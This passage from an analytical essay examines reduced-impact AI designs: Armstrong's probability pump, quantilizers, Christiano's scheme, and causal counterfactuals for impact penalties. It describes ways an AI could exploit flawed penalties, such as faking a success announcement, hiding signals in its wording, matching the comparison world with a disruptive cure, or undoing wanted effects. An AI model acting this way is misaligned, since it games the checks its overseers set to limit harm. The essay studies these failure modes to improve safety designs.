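According to a footnote in the paper, telling the AI to "ensure A happens" would be very dangerous, because the announcement A is only loosely connected with what people want. An AI with that goal could forge the announcement or threaten people until they made it. The comparison world has no powerful AI to do this. People there make the announcement because they have become rich, so it is a safe sign of success. The penalty therefore requires the actual world to resemble one where people really did get rich.

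This argument assumes that the AI's task utility rewards real wealth and that A appears only in the penalty. Suppose the designers carelessly reward the announcement too, and the AI breaks into the owners' accounts and posts it without making them richer. R can count this as a large impact only if the list of variables includes something that tracks the owners' wealth. The result also depends on how often people make the announcement falsely without an AI, through a mistake, a joke or a lie.

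Suppose people make a false announcement once in 100,000 cases. The table below shows R for an AI that brings about the real result with certainty and for one that just fakes the announcement, with the owners' wealth as the only variable.

| Chance that luck brings the real result | Share of announcements that are false with the AI off | R for real success | R for a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
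| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The penalty works as intended in the first row, but in the last row it favors the wrong AI. Real success there is so rare without the AI that nearly every announcement in the comparison world is false. An AI that fakes the announcement therefore matches that world and is measured as having little impact, while an AI that does what people asked is measured as having a large one.

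This is one reason why Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A|¬X) not to be too low. Their own reason is that a lucky success should be nothing unusual, so that the AI's world, which has to resemble it, is nothing unusual either. The false announcements add a more exact condition: luck must bring the real result much more often than people announce it by mistake. Stock prices are public, so a wrong claim about which stock did best would be rare and easy to correct. A cure for a disease that has defeated researchers for decades fails the condition, because a random selector or a chatbot would almost never hit on one, while people announce false cures fairly often. Better auditing of the announcement helps, but only until the chance of a lucky success falls below whatever error rate remains. (Rare successes distort the comparison world in other ways too, depending on how the designers suppose that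 the success came about.)

The penalty also leaves out every world in which nobody makes the announcement. Suppose the AI has a second scheme that has a 0.95 chance of producing the winning stock but crashes the world's markets whenever it fails. Nobody announces success after a crash, so the comparison never includes one. If the scheme and the honest recommendation look alike when they succeed, the scheme scores higher, because the recommendation has only a 0.9 chance of success. This gap did not arise when the message was held fixed, because the AI controls whether it sends a message but does not fully control whether its advice succeeds. The designers would need a separate penalty for the worlds where the AI fails.

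### A person as the substitute cause

Armstrong first worked out the idea using the example of a human adviser, and later simplified it to stocks. In his *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015), the AI shares its hidden box with a whole brain emulation, which sends its own message if the AI doesn't send one. If no emulation exists, its place could be taken by a human volunteer who is willing to die or take amnesia pills afterwards.

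The task is to earn ten million dollars within a year. The emulation runs fast enough to get three weeks of thinking time, and Armstrong supposes that its advice has a 0.1% chance of earning the money. The AI could almost certainly earn it. If people follow the advice and make the ten million dollars, that success alone multiplies the odds that the AI wrote the advice by about 1,000. The penalty, based on the test for traces after fifty years, excludes that factor and counts only additional evidence of the AI.

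A sensible person told not to do anything crazy is very unlikely to write a message that sets off self-replicating machines, and Armstrong thinks three weeks is too short for the person's aims to drift. He concludes that the AI has to find a message that would bring in the money and that the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of writing. He argues that such a message could not contain secret code for taking over the universe, and that the AI would instead give the best advice a person could ever give.

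The 0.01% figure follows from the odds. The emulation succeeds in 0.1% of cases, so a message that it writes in 0.01% of cases, and that always works, makes up a tenth of its successes. If the AI is certain to send that message, seeing it in a successful case multiplies the odds that the AI wrote it by ten. Messages that the emulation writes less often are stronger evidence that the AI was the author.

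However, the chance that a particular person would write any exact page of text is far below 0.01%, because the same advice can be worded in so many ways. The figure makes sense only for a type of advice, such as "buy shares in this company". If the test ignores the wording, the AI could hide a signal in its choice of words, which was one of the objections to the exempt wire. If the test includes the wording, the AI must choose its words as randomly as the emulation would.

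Armstrong adds that the goal should not be too extreme, because the AI can hide a large impact of its own within the impact of the goal itself. He also says designers should not rely on events with a probability below about 1 in 10,000, since odd things start to happen at such small probabilities.

A reader of the post pointed out that this kind of threshold trades usefulness against risk. The best human adviser would probably not convert the universe into machines, but might well propose something that causes a market crash or a civil war and leaves the clients rich. If one in twenty of the emulation's successes came from engineering a crash, such advice would have a 1 in 20,000 chance and fall below the threshold, but if one in five did, the chance would be 1 in 5,000 and the AI could use it.

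Another reader asked why anyone should think the emulation safe, since a human given the same power might be just as dangerous as an AI. Armstrong argued only that an emulation was unlikely to be able to write a single message that starts a takeover of the universe, as long as it did not get too much time to compute. The design's safety therefore depends on the emulation's limited ability as well as its good intentions, and giving it more time to raise the base rate of success would weaken the protection its limits provide.

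Armstrong also asks whose probabilities count, since the people outside, the AI and the hypothetical reasoner that examines the future could all disagree about how likely the emulation is to succeed. He expects the scheme to work if they agree and says there might be problems if they don't. A problem could arise, for instance, if people put the emulation's chance at 0.1% but the AI could predict the emulation's message exactly and knew it would fail. The AI would then give the lucky success, and so the comparison world, a probability of about zero.

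### From the best adviser to the luckiest chatbot

Three months later, Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, dropped the emulation, which had served only as a source other than the AI from which the message could credibly have come. For short answers, he thought, a chatbot with access to a huge collection of human responses could replace it, and designers could train the chatbot on financial news if they wanted financial advice. The AI would then behave like the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human adviser. Designers can calculate a chatbot's odds more precisely, and they don't have to wait for brain emulation to be invented.

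The thousand stocks are the simplest case. The replacement writer is an algorithm that picks a stock at random, so the set of answers is fixed and the base rate is exact. If the algorithm runs on physical noise, it also doesn't matter whose probabilities we use, because neither a person nor a superintelligence can predict which stock it will pick. The AI can't choose its wording either, only one stock out of a thousand, which carries about ten bits.

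The stock version needs somebody to write the list, so the AI can only rank options that people already have. The human version lets the AI search every plan a person could come up with, including plans nobody has thought of. Armstrong suggests a compromise in which internet users submit answers and the AI chooses the best. If the AI stays off, one of the same answers is chosen at random. This widens the range of options, but a user could submit a harmful answer that also meets the goal, so somebody would have to vet the list before the AI saw it.

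Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that all this machinery seemed to have only one purpose, to stop the AI from causing side effects, and that a more direct method existed. His version runs the AI under randomly chosen conditions:

- In 1% of cases, nobody runs the AI.
- In 1%, the AI runs and the operators shred its output.
- In 1%, the AI and a human each write an answer, an evaluator sees the AI's, and the operators then shred both.
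- In 1%, the same happens, but the evaluator sees the human's answer.
- In the remaining 96%, people use the AI's output as intended.

The AI receives one penalty if a hypothetical observer could tell the first case from the second, since that would mean running the AI had side effects. It receives another if the evaluator can tell its answers from the human's. Nobody has to lock a person in a box or kill anyone, and the questions need not be multiple choice.

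Christiano's method is simpler than Armstrong's, but it omits the success announcement that made Armstrong's AI useful. Its two penalties push the AI towards writing what the human would write, and the announcement was meant to help the AI go beyond imitation. The designers can't easily add the announcement to Christiano's method, because the operators shred both answers whenever the evaluator compares them. Nobody follows the advice in those cases, so the evaluator would have to predict success instead of observing it.

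A related scheme, which Christiano describes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, improves on imitation by having the human adapt to the AI's abilities. The human does the task in a way that the AI can copy, and the AI tries to pass for the human, until an evaluator can no longer tell them apart. Neither optimises for results in the world. But this works only for tasks that both can do, and the abilities they share may be much weaker than either's alone. If the human can move only by walking and the AI only by crawling, the AI learns to do neither. The probability pump is more ambitious, since it needs only a human or chatbot that could succeed once in a thousand attempts.

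### Using the pump more than once

A similar design, the quantilizer, makes it easier to see how far a rare success can be trusted. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as those a human might take, by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top 10% or 1%. A human would rarely consider a bizarre action, so the quantilizer rarely picks one.

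*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof of a bound on a quantilizer's expected cost. A quantilizer that chooses from the top share q of the base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

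The same arithmetic applies to the comparison world in the stock and human designs. For any disaster D,

P(D|¬X,A) ≤ P(D|¬X) / P(A|¬X)

If the emulation has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster and a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, then the chance of a disaster given that it succeeds is at most one in a million. If its chance of succeeding were also one in a billion, the limit would be 1, so it would be no constraint. This is a second reason to keep P(A|¬X) well above zero.

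A quantilizer picks at random from its top share, so the limit applies to its actual behaviour. The probability pump instead picks the single best option, which means the limit applies only to the comparison world. The AI's own behaviour is then safe only to the extent that R keeps it close to that world.

Carey's experiments give some idea of how quantilizers perform in practice, though they cover three simple simulated tasks and do not test success announcements. Each task had a flawed reward. In one, a simulated robot meant to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play achieved better true scores than the maximising agents in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, which copied the top 1% of recordings, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but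 the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

MIRI's announcement also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of stock trading. If a quantilizer chooses separately each trading day, the combined result of its choices can be much worse than the limit for any one day.

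Choosing among a thousand stocks raises the same difficulty. If the designers make one announcement for a series of four correct picks, its probability with the AI off, P(A|¬X), is (1/1000)⁴, or one in a trillion. Even two correct picks have a chance of one in a million, a hundred times below Armstrong's limit of 1 in 10,000. The designers could stay within that limit by using four questions with ten possible answers each, or one question with ten thousand. Either way, the answers total about 13 bits.

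Or they could make a separate announcement each year and treat the earlier successes as part of the background. Each year's penalty is then as small as the first year's, but no penalty measures the combined effect of all the successes. If every success multiplied the owners' fortune by ten, as in the paper's first example, four successes would turn a million dollars into ten billion. Very few people get that rich by luck, and someone that rich has far more power over the world than the owner of one good stock.

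Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a general form of this problem, in which the separate decisions of a series of low-impact AIs add up to a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output, and describe this as a patch for one particular issue. Indifference would remove an AI's reason to choose this year's stock as a step in a plan that a later AI will complete. It would not stop the money from accumulating, which would happen even if every AI honestly answered its own question. The owners would have to limit the total themselves, by deciding how often to ask and how much to stake.

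## Three ways to suppose the goal came about without the AI

In the stock example, only a lucky draw could produce success without the AI, and the draw was unconnected to anything else in the market. Few goals are like that. If a disease disappears while the AI is off, whatever cured it probably had other effects too. Before designers can compare the actual world with one "where the disease disappeared anyway", they have to decide how it disappeared.

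Write G for the event that the goal comes about, and W for a world as the chosen variables describe it. Designers can construct the comparison world in three ways:

- Conditioning, P(W|¬X,G): they ask what the world is probably like, given the news that the AI stayed off and the disease disappeared.
- Intervention, P(W|¬X,do(G)): they take the world with the AI off, stipulate that the disease disappears, leave everything that led up to that moment as it was, and work out what follows.
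- Naming a cause: they specify what cured the disease, for instance a lucky accident in a university laboratory, and work out what follows from that.

Armstrong and Levinstein use conditioning throughout. Besides the message and the announcement, they suggest conditioning on the successful deflection of an asteroid, because that outcome is so clear. In a footnote, they mention the alternative of supposing an event without treating it as evidence, but they keep to conditional probability "for the sake of simplicity".

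For X, the event that starts the AI, the simplification makes almost no difference, because random motion in the gas decides whether X happens, much as a coin toss assigns patients in a randomised trial. Learning that the gas blocked the signal therefore gives no evidence about rival laboratories, the weather or the markets. But learning that G happened is evidence about what caused it. For messages, Armstrong had already named a cause in *Reduced impact AI*, where Õ specifies, after Dewey's correction, that the gas typed the digits.

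### The rival laboratory

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that, with the AI off, a disease can disappear in two ways over the next ten years. A rival laboratory has a 0.02 chance of developing a technology that always upends the economy and cures the disease 90% of the time. Independently, there is a 0.001 chance that someone finds a cure by luck, with no other effects. The only variable on the list is whether the economy is in upheaval.

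With the AI off, the breakthrough produces a cure with probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the fluke adds a little under 0.001, for a total of about 0.019. Given that the disease disappeared, the chance that the breakthrough happened is therefore 0.018 / 0.019, or about 0.95. Conditioning thus produces a comparison world in which the economy has almost certainly been through an upheaval.

Now suppose the AI is on and finds a drug that is certain to work and leaves the economy alone. The rival laboratory still has a 0.02 chance of a breakthrough, but news of the cure no longer raises that chance, because the AI's drug already explains the cure. The probability of economic upheaval is 0.02 in the AI's world and about 0.95 in the comparison world, so the drug's R is about 0.93. If the AI instead uses a method that always upends the economy, R is about 0.05.

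| Plan | R, conditioning on a cure | R, intervening to cure | R, naming the fluke | R, naming the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cure | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cure that upends the economy | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

With conditioning, the AI prefers the disruptive cure at every positive μ. Raising μ doesn't help, because the disruptive cure also beats doing nothing until μ reaches about 19, and above that the AI does nothing. An AI that can choose its method at random scores even higher by upending the economy about 95 times in 100, because it then matches the comparison world exactly and R is zero, however large μ is.

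This is the opposite of what the penalty is for, and it happens even though the clean cure did not affect the economy. The 0.93 comes entirely from what can be inferred about the rival laboratory from news of a cure when there is no AI to account for it.

Even if most routes to a cure upend the economy, that is no reason to penalise a gentler one. A defender of conditioning might say that the comparison world should be a typical successful world, so the upheaval should be accepted as normal. That would be a reason to tolerate the disruptive cure when nothing gentler exists.

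Making the fluke more common would help, but its probability would have to rise from 0.1% to about 17% before the breakthrough accounted for less than a tenth of the cures. The designers could instead add a condition that rules out the breakthrough. Conditioning would then favour the next most likely explanation, which might be that a government had stopped counting cases. Similarly, if an asteroid misses Earth although nobody aimed the laser, the most likely explanation may be that astronomers had its orbit wrong. An AI that did aim the laser would then be penalised for leaving the astronomers' reputations intact. Ruling out such explanations one at a time would bring back the growing list of prohibitions.

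### Making the goal true by stipulation

The notation do(G) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, explains that do(X = x) stands for a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets X to x. The intervention overrides whatever normally determines X, and everything that depends on X still responds as usual. In the example, do(G) removes the disease and leaves the rival laboratory's chance of a breakthrough at 0.02.

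The two calculations differ only in how they weigh the possible histories. Let b stand for whether the breakthrough happened. Then

P(W|¬X,G) = Σ P(b|¬X,G) × P(W|¬X,G,b)

P(W|¬X,do(G)) = Σ P(b|¬X) × P(W|¬X,G,b)

where each sum runs over the two values of b. Conditioning gives the breakthrough the weight 0.95, its chance in the light of the cure. Intervention gives it 0.02, the chance it had all along. The second formula holds here because the breakthrough is the only thing that affects both the cure and the economy. With several such common causes, the AI's model would have to include them all.

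Lindner and colleagues propose something close to this when they discuss how to prevent offsetting. If designers have a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, they can identify the consequences of a task as the "children" of the goal state, the variables that the goal directly affects. The baseline should then stop the AI from interfering with those variables, while leaving it free to undo its other effects. Holding G true in both worlds provides much of this protection, because the comparison world then also includes the consequences of the cure. Lindner and colleagues add that many tasks have no single goal state and give reward bit by bit, and they leave that case open.

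The designers have to apply do(G) on both sides of the comparison:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X,do(G)) − P(V_w|¬X,do(G))|

Suppose do(G) is applied only to the world with the AI off, and the list of variables includes whether the disease persists. If the AI does nothing, its world has a 0.019 chance of a cure, while the comparison world is certain to have one, so its R is about 0.98. The AI is now penalized for doing nothing, and the penalty gives it a reason to force a cure. Applying do(G) to both worlds returns an idle AI's R to zero.

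The two-sided form also counts what happens when the AI's plan fails, which conditioning on success leaves out. If a plan cures the disease 95% of the time and wrecks the economy the other 5%, the economic damage counts at its full probability of 0.05, as long as it results from the plan going wrong and not from the disease persisting.

In the *reduced impact ai no back channels* thread under Armstrong's 2013 post, a reader had proposed another kind of intervention, which ignores whether the AI started. It compares the actual future with the one that would follow if the room kept its original contents and the wire carried some random output. It would then not matter if a stray cause switched the AI on, or if the AI ran more than once, because the room in the comparison world is as it was at the start. Armstrong replied that this did not seem to add much to X and ¬X, though he might be wrong.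 One advantage is that nobody has to infer how the message got onto the wire. The proposal specifies the contents of the room, but it does not cover a goal out in the world.

### What a cure consists of

Intervention gives sensible results in the table partly because the economy there responds only to the breakthrough. A real economy would also respond to the cure, and "the disease disappeared" does not specify how that happened. An expensive patented pill, a cheap vaccine, and every patient waking up well on the same morning would each affect drug companies, hospitals and governments differently.

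Epidemiologists have debated the same difficulty in studies of obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in a 2008 article that studies of how obesity affects mortality do not support meaningful causal conclusions, because they compare people by body mass index without specifying how anyone's index would change. Diet, exercise and surgery might bring the same person to the same index but with different chances of dying. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which criticises this view, quotes their remark that the outcome under an assigned index of 20 is "too vague a concept". A reply, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, defends the view by asking whether people in an imagined world without obesity lost the weight from their waists or their hips, since the evidence suggests that the effects on health would differ.

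Hernán and Taubman's argument about body weight also applies to AI goals. If "had this person weighed less" is too vague to have definite consequences, so is "had the disease disappeared".

Pearl rejects the argument as it applies to obesity. He agrees that different ways of losing weight have different side effects, but says those are effects of the method, while the effect of obesity itself depends only on how the body responds to it. He compares obesity with air pressure, which nobody can change without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. People can still sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects how bumpy a road feels without saying how the pressure got that way.

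The tyre example works because the ride depends on the tyre's pressure, not on how it reached that pressure. The effects of a cure do depend on how it came about, because an economy responds to factories, prices and patents, and people respond to what they believe happened. Pearl suggests a remedy when he accepts that body mass index is a coarse measure and says that obesity should ideally be a list of many factors. Designers could likewise replace "cured" with a fuller description of who recovers, when, at what cost, and what they think cured them, but a description that full would more or less specify a cause.

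If the description stays short, the stipulation can distort the comparison. For example, every patient in the comparison world might recover overnight without treatment, setting off a worldwide religious revival with probability 0.9. An ordinary drug would do so with probability 0.05. If the list includes religious observance, an AI that hands over the drug has an R of 0.85. An AI that secretly treats everyone in their sleep, so that the recovery looks like a miracle, has an R of nearly zero. The figures are invented, but any goal that would be startling if it came about without a cause will have this problem.

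Naming a cause avoids the vagueness, but the designers must then choose the cause, and allowing several does not spare them the choice. Pearl notes that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" yields a range of effects, not a single value, unless one adds further assumptions. In the laboratory example, "cured by the fluke or by the breakthrough" puts the chance of upheaval at either 0.02 or 1. If R is the smallest gap between the AI's world and either of these, both plans have an R of zero. If it is the largest gap, both have an R of 0.98. Either way, R cannot distinguish them. Averaging the two possibilities by how likely each is amounts to conditioning, which favours the disruptive cure. Somebody has to decide that the fluke is an acceptable way for the disease to disappear and that the breakthrough is not.

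Choosing the cause requires a judgement about good and bad, but a much smaller one than listing every harm, because the designers need to find only one acceptable cause.

Designers can also check whether the choice of cause matters by computing the comparison world under several named causes and seeing whether the results agree. The fluke and the breakthrough fail this check badly, with chances of 0.02 and 1. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* discusses a similar check for weight loss. Researchers cannot assign people to lose weight, only to treatments that may make them lose it. If several treatments that work by different mechanisms bring similar improvements in health, researchers have some reason to credit the weight loss itself. Agreement can't be taken for granted there either. A Belgian study, *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable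 diseases*, assumes that all ways of lowering body mass index have the same effect on disease, but concedes that this is unlikely to be true.

### Where to change history

A named cause also needs a date. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), by the philosopher David Lewis, gives the best-known account of when to place such changes. Lewis considered which worlds are most similar to ours when we suppose something that did not happen, such as President Nixon pressing the nuclear button. His most important standard of similarity is avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law, followed by matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small, local violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing, even in matters that people care about greatly.

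The closest world in which Nixon presses the button therefore matches ours until shortly before he does it. A small "miracle", perhaps a few neurons firing differently, then makes him press it, and the laws of nature hold from then on.

This differs sharply from conditioning. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2003) explains that "backtracking" claims, which say that the past would have been different if the present were, are usually false on Lewis's account. Conditioning routinely backtracks, because it treats the cure as evidence and revises the past to fit, which is why the comparison world included the rival laboratory.

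Lewis's recipe can be adapted to impact penalties: keep history as it was until the AI would have started, make a small change, and let the consequences follow. The fluke is a change of this kind, since it might need only a stray spore landing in the right dish. The rule also shows why some goals are harder to suppose achieved without the AI. If the change comes before the AI's start, the comparison world has a different past, and the AI is penalized for history it could not have affected. If the change comes after, the substitute cause has only as long as the AI takes to achieve the goal. An AI might cure a disease within a month, while an ordinary discovery would need years of trials, so a substitute that worked in a month would be close to a miracle. The comet message avoids this difficulty because a few digits on a wire are a small change that takes almost no time.

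Lewis's ranking of worlds is not safe to give an AI as a formula. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, such as heat spreading out, the ranking does not give the result Lewis wanted, that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. If so, an AI that searched for the "most similar" world with a cure might choose one with a strange past. Designers can avoid this by holding the past fixed directly instead of relying on a measure of similarity.

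### The controlled direct effect

The do(G) comparison has the same form as a quantity that Pearl defined in 2001 in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. A treatment can affect an outcome through some intermediate variable, or mediator, and also by other routes. A blood pressure drug, for example, may prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, and may also affect the heart in some other way. The controlled direct effect measures what remains when an intervention holds the mediator at a fixed value m:

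CDE(m) = E[Y|do(X = 1), do(M = m)] − E[Y|do(X = 0), do(M = m)]

Here X is the treatment, M the mediator and Y the outcome. For an impact measure, the treatment is switching the AI on, the mediator is the goal, and m is "achieved". If Y is 1 when the variables take a particular combination of values and 0 otherwise, the controlled direct effect is the difference in the probability of that combination. The two-sided R above is the largest absolute difference across all such combinations. No source cited here draws this connection, which rests only on the two formulas having the same form.

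The correspondence shows that the mistake in conditioning is a known kind of error. The rival laboratory affects both the mediator and the outcome, so comparing treated and untreated cases with the same mediator value mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the laboratory. The usual correction is to weight the possible histories by the probabilities they had before the mediator was observed, as the second sum does.

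Pearl's 2001 paper also defines a natural direct effect, in which the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. That version would not help an AI with a task. The disease would most likely persist without the AI, so the comparison would be between two worlds that both have the disease. The designers need the controlled version, which sets the mediator to the value they want.

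The analogy does not answer the objection about vague interventions. A controlled direct effect is only as well defined as the intervention do(M = m), and setting M to "the disease is gone" is vaguer than setting it to a particular blood pressure.

### Probabilities or single histories

All three constructions so far use probabilities. Much of the later work on impact measures instead compares what actually happens with one specific alternative, such as a single run of the inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues call such an alternative a counterfactual, and credit Armstrong and Levinstein with the argument that probabilities work better. The footnote in Armstrong and Levinstein uses the word differently, to mean supposing that something happens rather than learning that it did. Whether to suppose or learn is a separate choice from whether to use probabilities, so designers can suppose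 a cure by intervention and still compare probabilities, as the two-sided R does.

The argument for comparing probabilities rather than single histories rests on chaos, as in the case of the capricious voter. Suppose a town has a 0.3 chance of a storm in a given week whatever the AI does, but the AI's slightest movement changes which weeks are stormy. If designers compare one run with the AI against one run without it, the two will disagree about the storm with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. With ten independent variables of this kind, the runs will agree on all of them only about once in 230 tries. Almost anything the AI does then counts as impact, and only an idle AI can be sure of reproducing the baseline. If designers instead compare the chance of a storm with and without the AI, both are 0.3 and the difference is zero.

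Schwarz attributes a puzzle about a version of this problem to Sydney Morgenbesser. You bet on tails, and a fair coin lands heads. It seems obvious that you would have won if you had bet on heads. But on Lewis's account, the worlds where you bet differently depart from ours before the toss, so it is hard to see why the coin should land the same way in them. Anyone who compares single histories has to decide how every chance event after the departure would turn out. Comparing probabilities avoids this question, because the coin has a one in two chance of landing heads whichever way you bet.

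Lindner and colleagues suggest defining p(s|A) as the probability of a state s given the AI's actions, and p(s|B) as its probability given the actions the baseline prescribes. Both average over every disturbance the AI did not cause. The penalty would be some measure of the distance between the two distributions. In 2021, they knew of no concrete method that did this.

One difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how much the AI can predict. The voter's change of mood left R small only because nobody could foresee it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the pressure to do nothing grows as an AI gets better at predicting. An AI with a very good model of physics could work out that moving a crate today brings a storm next Tuesday, and the probability of that storm would then jump from 0 to 1. Such an AI faces nearly as much pressure to do nothing as one that compares single histories.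 They do not recommend making the AI worse at predicting, since it needs to predict to avoid harm. Averaging over outside disturbances might solve the problem if the designers choose the disturbances and the AI treats them as unknown even when it could work them out.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Armstrong and Levinstein found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is infinite for complete worlds, where one of the two probabilities is always zero. They suggested using a measure that is always finite but did not choose one.

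The constructions also differ in how many simulator runs they need. A designer could estimate the conditioned comparison world by running a simulator many times with the AI off and keeping only the runs in which the disease disappeared. In the laboratory example, that takes about 53 runs for each one kept, and about 950 of every thousand kept would contain the breakthrough. For a message of 40 random bits, one match takes about a trillion runs. With intervention, every run is usable, because the designer sets the goal in the simulator and lets the simulation continue. Outside a simulator nobody can set the goal directly, so the AI has to compute do(G) from its own model of what causes what. If that model leaves out the rival laboratory's effect on the economy, the penalty will be wrong whichever construction the designers use.

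## What the comparison exempts and what it still penalises

Whether designers infer how a goal came about, stipulate it, or name a cause for it, the same rule decides what counts as impact. An effect adds to R unless it is about as likely in the comparison world as in the actual one, so the more detail the two worlds share, the more effects are exempt. If they share only the fact that the cars are pink, the consequences of pink cars are exempt. If they also share the full recipe for the paint, so are the consequences of that recipe.

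Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who wrote the Arbital article on low impact, lists some effects that a good measure should sort correctly. It should ignore the ordinary consequences of a cancer cure and people's surprise at their pink cars, but count the spread of the self-replicating paint and the radioactivity that escapes when an AI shuts down a nuclear plant. In his last example, an AI's task makes it less likely that a hostile AI will one day consume the galaxies. That effect is enormous, but nobody would want the AI to avoid it. Yudkowsky thinks it is difficult, though perhaps possible, for a general impact measure to sort all of these correctly without further judgement about what is good.

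The table applies the three forms of comparison to these cases, for an AI that sends instructions for people to carry out. In the same-message form, noise produces the same instructions. In the same-success form, a replacement writer gives advice that happens to work. The bare goal state form doesn't specify the cause.

| Effect | Should it count? | Same message | Same success announcement | Bare goal state |
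|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients notice the cure, hospitals lose income, the population rises | No | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Owners see that ordinary paint has turned their cars pink | No | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Pink machines keep copying themselves | Yes | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Shutting down a reactor releases radiation | Yes | Ignored | Only the difference from a usual shutdown counts | Counted |
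| The task lowers the risk from a hostile AI | No | Ignored | Depends on who else could have succeeded | Ignored |

The same-message form ignores all the effects of the AI's message, because the comparison world contains the same message. If a noisy gas had produced the recipe for replicating paint, people would mix it just as readily, so the machines would spread in both worlds. The exemption applies only to effects of the message. If the AI instead used robots to paint the cars with ordinary paint and sent nothing through the wire, the cars in the comparison world would keep their old colours and the penalty would count every pink car in full.

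With a success announcement, the result depends on what lucky advisers do. People and chatbots can't design self-copying machines, so their successes almost never involve such machines. If one lucky paint job in 10,000 used self-copying machines, ordinary paint would have an R of 0.0001 and replicating paint an R of 0.9999.

Comparing against the bare goal state also penalises the machines, since a car being pink involves no replication. But it penalises ordinary painting too. Suppose the world has a billion cars and each needs five litres of paint, so in the actual world people buy five billion litres. In the comparison world, the cars have turned pink and nobody has bought any paint. If global paint sales are on the list of variables, ordinary painting has an R close to 1, and so does replicating paint. The basic formula takes the largest gap and cannot rise above 1, so it no longer distinguishes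 the two plans.

Designers could add up a separate gap for each variable, which would penalise the machines more because they disturb more things. Or they could add a little detail to the comparison, for instance that people painted the cars with ordinary spray guns. Paint sales then rise in both worlds, and the machines are still penalised. But each added detail also exempts its own consequences, so the designers have to stop before the description contains anything dangerous. A spray gun is safe to include because people know what it does, but they wouldn't know what an unfamiliar recipe from a superintelligent AI does.

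### When a wanted effect hides an unwanted one

The hostile AI case gives two reasons to exempt large wanted effects. The first is that the AI might otherwise undo them. Arbital gives the example of an AI releasing randomly generated hostile AIs to bring the risk back up to its previous level. The second is Yudkowsky's worry that an effect of this size would "max out and blur" the measure, and the basic formula shows how.

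Suppose the AI's task is to design a test that detects hostile AI programs. A hostile AI has a 0.5 chance of causing a disaster without the test and a 0.1 chance with it. Measured against a world with the AI off, this improvement alone gives a penalty of R = 0.4. If the AI's plan also brings an unrelated 0.3 chance of a famine, the largest gap in probability between the two worlds is for a disaster without a famine, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. R is then 0.43, so the serious danger of a famine adds only 0.03 to the penalty.

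If the comparison world also contains the test, the risk of a disaster is 0.1 in both worlds, so the plan without the famine has an R of zero. With the famine, the chance that neither the disaster nor the famine happens falls from 0.9 to 0.63, so R is 0.27. Exempting the wanted effect makes the penalty for the famine nine times as large.

The same-success form may not provide this benefit. If a working test appears although the AI stayed off, a likely explanation is that somebody else was running an equally capable AI. The risk from hostile AIs may be higher in that world, and the penalty would then count the actual world's greater safety as impact. This is the rival laboratory problem again, and designers can avoid it in the same way, by naming a cause that involves no such AI.

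### Most ways of painting a car

Yudkowsky considers a rule that could separate ordinary paint from replicating paint without relying on which of them people like. Most ways of painting cars pink lead to people seeing that their cars are pink, and very few lead to machines that keep copying themselves. A measure could therefore ignore the usual consequences of a finished task and count only the unusual ones. He offers this as a hypothetical and doubts that it captures the real distinction, partly because "most ways" would need a rigorous definition.

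Whether most ways of painting a car involve self-copying machines depends on how one counts them. Suppose there are ten methods that use ordinary paint and a million possible designs for a self-copying machine that paints. If each design counts as one way, 99.999% of the ways involve replication, and ordinary paint is the unusual choice. If all the machines together count as one way, ten of the eleven ways use ordinary paint. The count can also change as the AI becomes more capable. Arbital warns that a more intelligent AI considers a wider range of options, so "most ways" could mean brushes and spray guns to a weak AI and mostly nanotechnology to a strong one.

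In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, each method's weight is how often the replacement writer's advice leads to it, among the occasions when that advice works. The designers don't need to decide whether two machines count as two methods or one, because a person or a chatbot would almost never propose either. The weights also stay the same when the AI becomes more capable, since they describe a world in which the AI is off. They still depend on which replacement writer the designers choose, but the designers can inspect that writer.

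This does not answer Yudkowsky's other objection. An AI told to shut down a nuclear plant should err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, but a measure based on typical results would steer it towards a release of typical size.

Suppose that crews shutting down a certain type of plant release some radiation in 30% of cases. The AI knows their usual procedure and a cleaner one that releases radiation in only 1% of cases. Both procedures are sure to shut down the reactor, so both earn the same u, and the outcomes differ only in whether radiation escapes.

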